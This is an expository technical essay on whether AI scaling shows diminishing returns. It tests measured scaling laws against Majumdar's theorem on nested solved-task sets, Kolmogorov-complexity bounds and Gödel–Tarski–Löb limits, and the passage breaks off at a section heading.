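# Formal models of diminishing returns to AI scaling, tested against measured scaling laws

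## What diminishing returns means for AI scaling

Scaling means building a larger version of the same kind of AI system in the expectation that it will perform better. For the language models behind chatbots, three quantities grow. Parameters (N) are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Data (D) is the text the model learns from, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines compute (C) as the total amount of arithmetic in the training run, measured in floating-point operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C is roughly 6ND.

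AI performance improves with scale in a regular way, but more and more slowly. This is usually called diminishing returns, though people use the term for at least four different claims about AI. The best-known measurements support some of these claims and contradict another.

### Loss and scaling laws

The regularity is clearest in a measure called loss. At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one tenth would have a loss of 2.30.

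In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They found that loss follows a power law in parameters, data and compute, as long as neither of the other two limits performance. Under a power law, multiplying a resource by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by another fixed factor. In their fit, loss is proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. A fitted formula like this is called a scaling law, and the power is its exponent.

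Their formula lets loss fall all the way to zero, although they noted that the trend must level off at some point, because text is partly random and no predictor can guess all of it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built that limit into the formula. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

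L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly random. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.339 and β = 0.285. The two penalties make up the reducible loss, the part that more scale can remove.

Returns can diminish when one resource grows while another stays fixed, as Kaplan and colleagues had described and this formula shows. DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. By the formula, its finite size added about 0.05 to its loss and its finite data added about 0.22. Making Gopher infinitely large and training it on the same text would therefore have lowered its loss by only 0.05. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla,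 which had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Its finite size and data added 0.09 and 0.14, a lower total than Gopher's.

Developers can avoid lopsided growth by splitting each compute budget between model size and data to minimize loss. Both penalties then shrink in proportion, and the reducible loss becomes a power law in compute alone, K·C^−γ, with γ = αβ/(α+β). Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, get γ = 0.155 from Hoffmann's constants (0.178 from a later refit). Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, write the total loss as L = 1070·C^−0.155 + 1.7.

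### Four claims under one name

Someone who says that scaling has diminishing returns may mean any of the following:

- Each extra unit of compute adds less than the unit before it (the per-unit claim).
- Each doubling of compute adds less, in absolute terms, than the doubling before it (the per-doubling claim).
- Each doubling removes a smaller fraction of what remains than the doubling before it (the fractional claim).
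- Gains tend to zero in the long run (the long-run claim).

The per-unit claim is easy to satisfy. Going from 1,000 units of compute to 2,000 takes 1,000 more units, and the next doubling takes 2,000. So even if every doubling brings the same gain, the average unit in the second doubling brings half as much as in the first. The fractional claim is much harder to satisfy, and it implies the per-doubling claim, since a smaller fraction of a smaller remainder is a smaller amount. The long-run claim concerns only the limit, so it could hold even if gains rose for the next twenty doublings, as long as they eventually vanished.

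Writers use "diminishing returns" for all four claims. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) makes the per-unit claim that each added unit of parameters, data or compute improves loss by less. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) applies the phrase to an OpenAI chart on which the o1 model's accuracy on competition mathematics problems rises in a straight line against compute on a logarithmic scale. Each doubling of compute therefore adds the same number of points, so the per-unit claim is true on that chart and the per-doubling claim is false.

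*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes a per-tenfold version of the per-doubling claim about MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. It estimates that each further tenfold rise in compute (C) adds only one or two percentage points. But its fitted curve has a ceiling near 95%, and the gain per tenfold rise shrinks as C^−0.554, so each tenfold rise closes about 72% of the remaining gap to the ceiling. The estimated gains are small mostly because scores are already close to that ceiling.

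In *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, Majumdar (2026) proves the long-run claim for any series of systems in which each larger system solves everything the smaller ones solve.

"Diminishing returns" is often also used for another complaint, that progress requires large increases in resources at every scale. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) puts the usual exponents between 0.05 and 0.10 and points out that, at 0.1, halving the loss takes 2^10 = 1,024 times the resources. The paper calls this unsustainable, and it may be, but the complaint would still apply if the fraction of the loss removed by each doubling of resources never fell.

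### The claims on a measured curve

If reducible loss is proportional to C^−0.155, a tenfold rise in compute multiplies it by 10^−0.155, or about 0.70. The table starts where reducible loss equals 1.00 and counts compute in multiples of the starting amount. On the curve of Gundlach and colleagues, that amount is about 3.5 × 10^19 operations.

| Compute | Reducible loss | Drop from the row above | Share of the remainder removed | Average drop per added unit |
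|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – | – | – |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 30% | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 30% | 0.0023 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 30% | 0.00016 |

The per-unit claim holds. The average gain per unit of compute is about fourteen times smaller in each row than in the row above, which agrees with the general result in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) that the gain per added unit falls as C^−(γ+1). The per-doubling claim also holds. The absolute gains from successive tenfold increases in compute are 0.30, 0.21 and 0.15, and the gains from successive doublings shrink in the same way. The long-run claim holds too, because the gains go to zero as the remainder does.

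The fractional claim fails because every tenfold rise in compute removes 30% of what remains, and every doubling about 10%, whatever the model's size. Each halving of the remainder takes roughly 90 times the compute, a figure that *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) also gives.

This constancy is why scaling curves look straight on logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the remainder by the same factor, so the line drops by the same amount. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the algebra, which in the symbols used here is log(L − E) = log K − γ log C, a straight line with slope −γ. If the fraction removed were falling, the line would flatten towards the right. A logarithmic plot is therefore a good check on the fractional claim, but a poor guide to the other three. Forethought warns that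 such plots can mislead the eye. In the compute graph of Kaplan and colleagues, the line runs from corner to corner, yet the loss only halves, from 6 to 3, while compute rises a millionfold.

The line is straight only after the floor E is subtracted. Adding 1.7 back to the reducible losses in the table gives total losses of 2.70, 2.40, 2.19 and 2.04, so successive tenfold increases remove 11%, 9% and 7% of the total. The fractional claim is therefore true of total loss on the same data. Forethought's essay concludes from the resulting bend in Chinchilla's curve that returns there are worse than a power law. That is correct for total loss, but a floor above zero is enough to produce the bend, and no system, however large, could remove the floor. Reducible loss is the better measure of how well models learn, but it depends on E, which is estimated from the fit and has not been measured directly.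 The refit puts E at 1.82 instead of 1.69, and once the reducible loss is down to 0.34, a shift of that size changes it by more than a third.

The choice of scale matters even more than the choice of floor. If we measure progress by how many powers of ten the remainder has shrunk, each tenfold rise in compute adds 0.155, and the per-doubling claim is false. If we instead use the reciprocal of the remainder, which goes 1.00, 1.43, 2.04, 2.92, the gains are 0.43, 0.61 and 0.88, so each tenfold rise adds more than the last.

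Fogelson and colleagues argue that both of these scales can have a practical meaning. If errors on a task shrink along with the reducible loss, the powers of ten correspond to the levels of reliability engineers use (90%, 99%, 99.9%). The reciprocal corresponds to the length of task a system can complete at a fixed success rate, provided that every step has to succeed and the steps fail independently. Those conditions need their own evidence. Whether or not they hold, the same curve can show falling, constant or rising returns per doubling, depending on the scale. The per-unit claim holds on all three scales.

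### Falling short of the known curve

The pseudonymous writer Gwern points out in a short note, *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, that if returns have diminished in some sense all along, then observing that they diminish is not news. Gwern proposes keeping the phrase for results worse than the known power laws predict.

Gwern made this argument at greater length in November 2024, in the comments on economist Scott Sumner's Econlib post *The importance of diminishing returns*. Sumner had suggested that language models face severe diminishing returns to more data, citing a Bloomberg report that three leading companies were getting less than they had hoped from their newest models. Gwern replied that developers had already measured those diminishing returns in detail and used the power laws to design their models. He said the rumours mattered only because they hinted that the new models had done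 worse than the power laws predicted.

Even then, Gwern wrote, the rumours were compatible with several different events. A training run might have failed for technical reasons. The new model might have predicted text less well than the scaling curve implied. It might have predicted text as well as expected without doing better on tests of skill, or done better on the tests without seeming more useful to users. Or the developers might not have scaled up very far. Earlier generations of OpenAI's GPT models had come with roughly hundredfold increases in compute, so a tenfold increase should give a subtler improvement. In the worked example, a hundredfold increase removes 51% of the reducible loss and a tenfold increase removes 30%. A model may therefore disappoint its users after a tenfold increase even if its loss is exactly what the scaling curve predicts.

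Gwern's usage takes the curve as given, so it doesn't address whether the gains along the curve are worth the resources they require. Forethought and *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* raise that concern. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, covers both predictability and this concern, arguing that scaling laws keep progress predictable despite diminishing returns, but that those returns still mean a rising burden that better hardware and algorithms have to offset. Gwern's question is still more useful for testing a theory, because it has a definite answer once someone has written down a curve and a new model has arrived.

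A scaling law describes only the models that researchers have trained so far. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their scaling laws, and a fit over a finite range cannot show that the trend must continue or that it must stop. A formal model instead derives falling gains from assumptions about how AI systems grow. Does any such model show that one of the four claims must hold for real systems, which may not satisfy its assumptions? If so, do the measurements support that claim?

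## The theorem that gains vanish when solved tasks are nested

Majumdar's proof of the long-run claim assumes that the tasks stay the same as the systems grow, and that each larger system can still solve whatever the smaller ones could. It assumes nothing about neural networks or loss curves. The proof is only a few lines long, and its conclusion is weaker than the phrase "diminishing returns" suggests.

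### The model

The task space Ω is the set of all tasks someone might give a system. Majumdar's examples include predicting missing values in data and answering structured reasoning questions. The task distribution μ gives each task a probability weight based on how often it comes up. If a third of all requests are for translations, the translation tasks have a combined weight of one third.

Majumdar's first assumption is that Ω and μ are the same for every system in the series. Otherwise a system could score higher than its predecessor just because the tasks had become easier. The assumption also makes every result specific to one choice of μ. As Majumdar had argued in *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), the claim that a system is generally intelligent has no definite meaning without specified tasks and frequencies, and an arbitrarily small shift in those frequencies can make such a claim false.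 The theorem's measure, the share of tasks a system solves, is less sensitive to such shifts, changing by at most one percentage point if 1% of the weight moves from some tasks to others.

Each system S_n has three parts. Its model class is the set of probability distributions it can represent, its reasoning theory is the set of principles it can reason with, and its inference procedure produces an answer to each task. Majumdar calls a series of systems expanding if each model class and each reasoning theory contains the one before it. The definition puts no condition on the inference procedure, which causes a problem later. The index n only counts steps, and a step can stand for more parameters, more data, more compute or better algorithms.

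The solved-task set A_n contains every task for which S_n produces a valid solution. What counts as valid depends on the task. It might be a prediction error below some threshold, or a logically valid answer. Coverage is the combined weight of the solved tasks,

U(n) = μ(A_n),

which is the probability that S_n solves a task drawn at random. The marginal gain from one step is the difference between two successive values,

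Δ(n) = U(n+1) − U(n).

The second assumption is capability preservation. If S_n can solve a task, then the model and the chain of reasoning that solved it remain available in the next system. Majumdar concludes from this that the solved-task sets are nested: A_1 lies inside A_2, which lies inside A_3, and so on. This step, the nesting lemma, has a gap, but the main theorem is sound wherever nesting holds.

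### The proof

If the solved-task sets are nested, coverage never falls from one system to the next. It also can't exceed 1, because it is a probability. A sequence that never falls and has an upper bound must approach a limit, which Majumdar writes as U∞.

Now add up the gains. The intermediate values cancel, which leaves

Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(n−1) = U(n) − U(1).

As n grows, the right-hand side approaches U∞ − U(1), which is at most 1. The gains are never negative and their infinite sum is finite, so they must tend to zero. If infinitely many gains were at least 0.01, for example, the first 101 of those would add up to more than 1.

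The same argument covers steps of any size. Because coverage approaches a limit, the total gain from S_n to any later system also tends to zero as n grows, whether the later system uses one more unit of compute, twice as much or a thousand times as much.

### A series whose gains rise before they fall

Suppose nine systems have the coverage shown below, and each uses twice the compute of the one before it. The last column gives each gain as a share of the weight the previous system left unsolved.

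| System | Coverage | Gain | Share of unsolved weight removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 19% |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 36% |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 44% |
| 7 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 48% |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 46% |
| 9 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 43% |

The gains grow over the first four steps, from 0.04 to 0.25, and shrink over the last four, so the per-doubling claim is false for the first half of the series and true for the second. The fractional claim is false for longer, because the share removed keeps rising until the seventh system. Even the per-unit claim is false at the start. If the first system uses one unit of compute, the next three add one, two and four units, and coverage rises by 0.04 per unit each time.

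The theorem allows all of this. It requires only that the gains after the ninth system eventually go to zero, which they must, because only 0.04 of the weight is left. In the discussion, Majumdar states that the weight of newly solvable tasks "necessarily decreases" as systems cover more of the task space. The proof does not establish this, and in this series that weight grows about sixfold while coverage rises to 0.55.

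### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not determine the level at which coverage settles. Halving every number in the table gives a series that levels off near 0.5 instead of near 1, and the theorem applies to that series too. Majumdar adds results from logic about tasks that stay unsolved, but these do not determine the final level either.

The theorem also doesn't determine when the decline begins. Avigad, Dean and Rute (2011), in *Metastable convergence theorems*, point out that a sequence which never falls and stays between 0 and 1 can remain at 0 for a long time and then rise to 1 unpredictably, so no amount of past data shows how soon it will settle. Even knowing the rule behind the sequence may not help. *A computational study of a class of recursive inequalities* (2022) restates a known result that for some rising, bounded sequences of fractions, an algorithm can compute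 every term but none can compute the limit. So in principle, a program could give the exact coverage of every future system, yet no program could take any chosen threshold and compute when the remaining gains will stay below it.

The ceiling does limit the number of large gains, since the sequence cannot rise by a given amount ε more than about 1/ε times, as Avigad and colleagues note. At most twenty steps can add 0.05 or more, but those steps may all come at the start or be separated by long periods of little growth. The ceiling also makes such periods inevitable. If we divide the series into runs of ten steps, at least one of the first eleven runs must add less than 0.1 in total, because otherwise coverage would exceed 1. Any long enough series therefore contains a plateau, so a plateau is weak evidence that growth has ended.

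If we also assume that the gains never rise from one step to the next, we can say how fast they must shrink. The first n gains are then each at least as large as the nth, and they sum to at most 1, so the nth gain is at most 1/n. Olivier's theorem, which *Almost Supermartingale Extensions of Olivier's Theorem* (2026) traces to an 1827 paper, gives the slightly stronger result that the gains eventually shrink faster than 1/n.

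That is still a loose limit. If each step is a doubling of compute, it allows the fiftieth doubling to add as much as 0.02. If the unsolved weight instead shrank by 10% per doubling, as reducible loss does on the measured curve, the fiftieth doubling would add less than 0.001. (Majumdar derives a separate bound for prediction tasks, which does not extend to tasks in general.)

*Some open problems concerning the convergence of positive series* (2012) stresses that the condition that gains never rise is essential. For example, gains of 1/2 at step 2, 1/4 at step 4, 1/8 at step 8 and so on, with no gain at the steps between, add up to 1. Yet each nonzero gain is exactly 1/n, so the gains do not shrink faster than 1/n. Without the condition, the result holds only "in density", which means that it holds after we drop some exceptional steps that make up a vanishing share of all steps. The series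 in the table breaks the condition until its gains peak. Olivier's theorem would apply from the peak onwards if the gains never rose again, but an observer partway through a real series would not know whether the peak had passed.

### Why no finite record can refute it

Any finite list of gains is compatible with the theorem, as long as none is negative and together they leave coverage below 1. For example, twenty equal gains of 0.04 would raise coverage from 0 to 0.80. The gains could then stop or gradually shrink, and the theorem's conclusion would still hold. Developers will build only finitely many systems, so nothing they observe can contradict that conclusion.

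The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* discusses the hypothesis that all but finitely many ravens are black. No finite sample contradicts this hypothesis, because a naturalist who finds a hundred white ravens can count them all as exceptions. The statement that gains tend to zero has the same form, because it means that for any positive threshold, however small, all but finitely many gains lie below it.

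Researchers can still show that the theorem does not apply by finding a single task that a smaller system solves and a larger one fails, since the two sets of solved tasks are then not nested.

### How much follows from the ceiling alone

Most of the conclusion comes from measuring progress on a scale that stops at 1. If every system in a series is scored between 0 and 1, the average gain over n steps is the last score minus the first, divided by n, so it cannot exceed 1/n. Over a hundred steps, the average gain is at most 0.01. This limit applies to any sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, even random ones, so it does not depend on the solved tasks being nested.

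*Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) used the ceiling in this way long before Majumdar. It considered a numerical measure of intelligence on which a theoretical agent called AIXI attains the maximum score, and concluded that any real system can raise its score only by a bounded amount. The argument does not require smarter agents to keep their predecessors' abilities. In one example, a chess program's intelligence at time t equals t, and perfect play has intelligence 1. The program improves at a constant speed until it reaches the maximum, so a ceiling alone does not make gains taper off. The essay leaves open how far below the maximum humans are. If they are far enough below it, a bounded rise could look like an explosion to them.

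The average gain vanishes even without nesting, but nesting makes the individual gains vanish too. Without it, a score could alternate between 0.4 and 0.6 forever, gaining 0.2 at every second step. Nesting rules this out because it stops coverage from falling. The proof would also work unchanged under a weaker condition, where each larger system could lose a few old tasks as long as it solved new ones of at least equal weight, because coverage would still never fall.

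Because solved tasks are fully nested in Majumdar's model, Δ(n) is the weight of the tasks that the larger system solves and the smaller one could not. Without nesting, Δ(n) is that weight minus the weight of the tasks that only the smaller system solves. Suppose that odd-numbered systems solve one half of the tasks by weight and even-numbered systems solve the other half. Coverage is then always 0.5 and every gain is zero, even though each new system solves the half that its predecessor failed.

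A related result holds without the preservation assumption if a task counts as new only when no earlier system in the series solved it. Each task can then be new only once, so the weights of the new tasks sum to at most 1 across the series, and the weight added by each successive system must tend to zero. But this result describes what the systems have solved collectively, and users of the latest system may care more about what that system can solve.

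### The gap in the nesting lemma

Majumdar argues for nesting by considering a task that S_n solves. By the second assumption, the solution remains available in the next system, so Majumdar concludes that the next system also solves the task. But the solved-task set contains only tasks for which a system produces a valid solution, and a solution can be available without the system producing it.

A trivial example shows that the conclusion does not follow. Let S_2 have the same model class and reasoning theory as S_1, but give it an inference procedure that returns a blank page for every task. The series is expanding by Majumdar's definition, and every old solution is still available in principle, but S_2 solves nothing. In a more realistic example, the larger system has valid solutions available for more tasks but selects them less reliably. If S_1 has a valid solution available for 60% of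 tasks and selects it 90% of the time, while S_2 has one for 80% of tasks but selects it only 60% of the time, coverage drops from 54% to 48%.

The argument lacks the premise that the larger system's inference procedure still produces a valid solution whenever the smaller system's did. If "available" is read to include this, the second assumption already contains the nesting it is supposed to establish. Redefining A_n as the set of tasks for which a valid solution is available would make the sets nested and the gains vanish, but U(n) would then measure what a system could do with perfect selection instead of what it does.

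The two measures can differ widely in practice. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on geometry and had it answer each of 441 hard problems sixteen times. At least one of the sixteen attempts gave the correct number for 68.9% of the problems, but a weighted vote, in which a second trained model judged how much each answer should count, chose the correct number for only 38.0%. A single attempt was right 24.2% of the time on average. The vote did particularly badly on problems where the correct number came up only once or twice. As the number of attempts grew, and the computation with it, the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising after the vote's accuracy had nearly levelled off.

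Yue and Qu also found that the results depend heavily on what counts as a valid solution. For each of 195 problems, they picked one derivation that ended in the correct number and asked another language model whether the given facts supported the reasoning, without telling it whether the answer was right. It judged 12 of the derivations to be supported. Because the derivations were specially selected and the judge was a model, this figure is not an estimate for all of the system's output. It suggests, though, that A_n could be much smaller if a solution had to include sound reasoning.

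A general result explains why more attempts do not close the gap. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that repeated sampling can make a useful candidate increasingly likely to appear, but that generating one does not make it easier to recognize. Recognizing it takes separate information about the candidates' quality, for instance from a program that checks them.

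*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines the shortfall as the share of problems with a correct answer among the attempts, minus the share for which the system selects one. For the vote in the geometry experiment, the shortfall is about 31 percentage points. A perfect verifier would reduce it to zero. The paper reports that with perfect verifiers, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters can match the 70-billion-parameter version on mathematics tests, which means that the smaller model's attempts already contained many correct answers that it could not pick out.

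These experiments show that we cannot safely assume, as the lemma requires, that a system will produce a solution because it is available. They don't show how often a system loses old solutions as it grows, because none of them compares what a larger system solves with what a smaller one solved.

A reliable verifier can also guarantee nesting. The larger system runs its predecessors on each task and returns any of their answers that passes the check, so it never loses a task that they solved. This takes extra computation, but it is feasible in formal mathematics, where the proof checker Lean can confirm a correct proof with certainty. However, Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that Lean cannot process every mathematical proof, human judges are expensive and inconsistent, and language models acting as judges often accept wrong answers. With only such imperfect checks, a larger system may reject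 a correct answer that its predecessor would have given.

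## The bound for prediction tasks and the limits from logic

The main theorem does not establish how fast gains shrink or where coverage settles. Majumdar gives an explicit bound on the gain from each step, but it applies only to prediction tasks and shrinks too slowly to be useful for forecasting. Majumdar also uses three theorems of logic to argue that some tasks always stay unsolved. These theorems limit coverage only if the task distribution gives weight to unprovable sentences.

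### Weighting predictors by their complexity

In a prediction task, a system sees a context c and has to predict an outcome y from a finite list. The context could be the start of a sentence and the outcome its next word. Majumdar considers a countable class of hypotheses. Each hypothesis h is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible outcome in every context.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost always has a complexity of about a million bits or more, because no program much shorter than the record can print it. Switching programming languages changes K by at most a constant. For a hypothesis h, K(h) is the complexity of its description.

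Majumdar uses a version of K in which no valid program is the beginning of another, which lets us turn complexities into probabilities. If we write a program by flipping a fair coin for each bit, the chance of producing a particular program of k bits is 2^−k. The same flips can't produce two different programs, because neither is the beginning of the other, so the chances of all programs add up to at most 1. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) uses this argument to prove that the sum of 2^−K(x) over all strings x is at most 1.

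Each hypothesis can therefore have a prior weight

w_h = 2^−K(h) / Z,

where Z is the sum of 2^−K(h) over the whole class, so that the weights add up to 1. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. The idea comes from Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s.

The nth system in this part of the paper uses only hypotheses of complexity n or less. The combined weight of the hypotheses it leaves out is the tail mass, τ_n. As n grows, τ_n tends to zero, because every hypothesis has finite complexity and is eventually included.

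### From the tail mass to a bound on the gain

Let q be the forecast that averages all hypotheses by weight, q_n the average over those with complexity up to n, and r_n the average over the rest. Then

q = (1 − τ_n)·q_n + τ_n·r_n, and so q − q_n = τ_n·(r_n − q_n).

The total variation distance between two forecasts is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outcomes. This distance cannot exceed 1, so the equation implies that q_n is within τ_n of q.

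The system uses its forecast to choose an action, which then costs it between 0 and 1 depending on the outcome. It picks the action with the lowest expected cost, and R is that lowest cost, averaged over contexts. If two forecasts are a distance d apart, the expected cost of any action differs by at most d between them, and so does the lowest cost. Hence R(q_n) is within τ_n of R(q). Majumdar defines utility as −R, which gives

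|gain| ≤ |R(q_n) − R(q)| + |R(q) − R(q_(n+1))| ≤ τ_n + τ_(n+1) ≤ 2τ_n.

The paper defines total variation distance as twice the quantity used in its proof, so the stated distance can reach 2 while the proof relies on a maximum of 1. The error doesn't affect the result, because costs lie between 0 and 1 and the smaller distance is enough to limit how much they change.

Comparing q_n with q_(n+1) directly gives a tighter bound. They differ only because of the newly admitted hypotheses, so the gain is at most (τ_n − τ_(n+1))/(1 − τ_(n+1)). If the tail mass drops from 0.05 to 0.04, Majumdar's bound allows a gain of 0.09, while the direct comparison allows only about 0.01. But the gains from all later steps can still total as much as 0.05, so a forecaster would need to know how fast τ_n falls.

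### Expected cost and actual cost

R is the expected loss if the system's own forecast is right, and the actual loss can be very different. Suppose a coin always lands heads and a wrong prediction has a loss of 1. One system gives heads a probability of 0.499, so it predicts tails and is always wrong. The next system gives heads a probability of 0.501, so it predicts heads and is always right. R is 0.499 for both systems, so the gain in Majumdar's utility is zero, although the error rate has dropped from 100% to 0%.

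The bound limits actual performance only where one action is clearly best. If the best action under the full forecast q beats every alternative by more than 2τ_n, the nth system and all later ones also choose it, so their actual performance in that context stays the same. Where the margin is smaller, a tiny change in the forecast can change the action.

The bound also depends on each hypothesis in Majumdar's average keeping its prior weight, whatever the context contains. Solomonoff's method instead shifts weight toward hypotheses that have predicted the data well.

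Suppose there are only two hypotheses for a series of binary outcomes. The simpler one treats them as coin flips. The other is a rule that predicts each outcome with certainty, with a prior weight of 2^−20, or about one in a million. With fixed weights, adding the rule changes the forecast by at most one part in a million. But if the rule has been right 100 times in a row, updating the weights multiplies its odds by 2^100. The system with the rule is then almost certain of the next outcome, while the system without it still gives each outcome a probability of 1/2. Adding the rule therefore lowers the expected error rate by almost 0.5, far more than 2τ_n, which is about 0.000002 here.

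Training a language model is also a way of learning from data, so applying the bound to trained models requires a further argument.

### Why the tail mass falls so slowly

If the class contains every computable hypothesis, it has at least one for each finite string of zeros and ones. For a string x of length m, we can number the contexts and let the hypothesis predict the ith bit of x in the ith context. The hypothesis then has the same complexity as x, to within an additive constant.

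More than half of the strings of length m have a complexity of at least m − 1, because there are fewer than 2^(m−1) programs of length m − 2 or less. Their complexity is not much higher than that either. A program can print any string of length m if it contains a description of m, which takes K(m) bits, followed by the string itself. The complexity is therefore at most m + K(m) plus a constant, and each string's hypothesis has a weight of at least 2^−(m+K(m)) times a constant. Adding up the weights of more than 2^(m−1) such hypotheses gives at least c·2^−K(m), where c is a positive constant. If m is slightly larger than n, all of them are too complex for the nth system, so

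τ_n ≥ c·2^−K(m) for every m more than a fixed amount above n.

The right-hand side depends on the length of the shortest description of m, and very large numbers can have short descriptions. For example, 10^(10^10) is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros, but a short program can compute it. If that program is 200 bits long, τ_n cannot drop below c·2^−200 until n is close to 10^(10^10).

Adding up the weights for all lengths m > n shows that τ_n is at least a constant times the sum of 2^−K(m) over those lengths. Andreev (2017), in *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity*, studies how large n must be for this sum to fall below 2^−j, and this n grows faster than any computable function of j. The complexity that a system in Majumdar's series needs to bring τ_n below 2^−j therefore also grows faster than any computable function of j.

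A proof by contradiction shows why. Suppose a program could compute a function f(n) that tends to zero and is never smaller than τ_n. For any j, we could search for the first n at which f(n) is below c·2^−j. Since τ_n is then also below c·2^−j, every number sufficiently far above n must have a complexity greater than j. But we can describe one such number, n plus a fixed amount, using only the value of j and the fixed text of the search program. Writing down j takes roughly 2·log₂(j) bits, or about 20 bits for j = 1,000, so for large j the description is shorter than j bits. The number would then have a complexity both above and below j, which is impossible.

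So no computable function that tends to zero stays above τ_n. Majumdar calls the bound a "rate-type" refinement of the main theorem, but it gives no rate that anyone could calculate. The bound still supports the long-run claim, since τ_n tends to zero.

Actual gains may shrink much faster than the bound. By the equation for q − q_n, leaving out the tail changes nothing if the missing hypotheses have the same average prediction as the included ones. A different prior can also make the bound itself shrink quickly. If we number the hypotheses and give the kth a weight of 2^−k, the tail mass after the first n is exactly 2^−n. But the bound then shrinks quickly because of the weights we chose. A bound that describes real systems would need measurable weights, such as the frequencies of different tasks.

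The index n also doesn't correspond to compute. K measures the length of a program, not its running time, so a hypothesis with low complexity may take longer to run than any computer could manage. Nobody could build Majumdar's systems exactly, because no program can compute K for every hypothesis to determine which ones belong in the nth system.

### Three theorems about formal theories

The logical part of the paper covers tasks in which a system must determine whether a mathematical sentence is true. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of deduction, and it decides a sentence if it proves either the sentence or its negation. Majumdar treats the reasoning component of the nth system as a theory T_n and counts a sentence as solved if T_n decides it. Each theory must contain basic arithmetic, have axioms that a program can list, and be consistent, which means that it never proves both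 a sentence and its negation.

J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that every such theory leaves some sentence undecided. The proof sets all possible proofs in a list and constructs a sentence ρ with the meaning "for every proof of this sentence, an earlier entry in the list proves its negation". Suppose the theory proved ρ. It could then go through the finitely many earlier entries and confirm that none of them proves the negation. That would show ρ to be false, so the theory would prove the negation as well and be inconsistent. A similar check rules out a proof of the negation. Majumdar uses Rosser's theorem to supply an undecided sentence ρ_n for each T_n. (Kurt Gödel's original version of the theorem needs a stronger assumption than consistency.)

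Alfred Tarski proved that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If one did, we could construct a sentence that is true exactly when the formula does not pick it out. Majumdar concludes that a system reasoning in this language cannot define truth for all of its own sentences. A formula can pick out the sentences that a given T_n proves, so these can never be exactly the true ones. The theorem does not by itself identify a sentence that T_n fails to decide.

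Under Martin Löb's theorem of 1955, a theory that proves "if φ is provable, then φ" also proves φ. When φ is the false sentence 0 = 1, the conditional amounts to a statement of the theory's own consistency, so a theory that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1. Majumdar concludes that a system cannot in general certify its own reasoning. The paper writes this guarantee as one statement about all sentences φ, but expressing it as a single sentence would require the truth formula that Tarski ruled out. The actual tasks are separate guarantees, one for each φ, and T_n can prove the guarantee for φ only if it proves φ.

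Limits from logic apply to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change is useful. Schmidhuber (2003) notes in *Gödel Machines* that even with unlimited computing power, the machine must ignore improvements whose usefulness it cannot prove, for example because its axioms are too weak.

### The faulty step in Corollary 1

In Corollary 1, Majumdar states that the undecided sentence ρ_n lies outside A_n, the set of all tasks that the nth system solves. Majumdar correctly notes that ρ_n is outside the set of sentences that T_n decides, then concludes that ρ_n is also outside A_n because A_n contains that set. This inference is invalid, because a sentence outside the smaller set may still be in the larger one.

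The system might solve ρ_n without a proof in T_n, depending on what counts as a valid solution. If the correct verdict, "true" or "false", is enough, the system can guess it. For the corollary to hold, we have to assume that the logic tasks in A_n are exactly the sentences that T_n decides.

This is a substantial assumption, because the paper's claim that A_n contains every sentence T_n decides can also fail. As with the nesting lemma, a proof may exist without the system producing it. A consistent theory can also prove false sentences. For example, suppose we add to the standard axioms of arithmetic the false axiom that they are inconsistent. Another theorem of Gödel's shows that the enlarged theory is still consistent if the original one is. The enlarged theory decides incorrectly whether the standard axioms are consistent, yet the task counts as solved under Majumdar's definition. The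 repaired corollary therefore suits an idealized theorem prover that has true axioms, finds every proof that exists and never answers without one.

### Undecided now and undecided for ever

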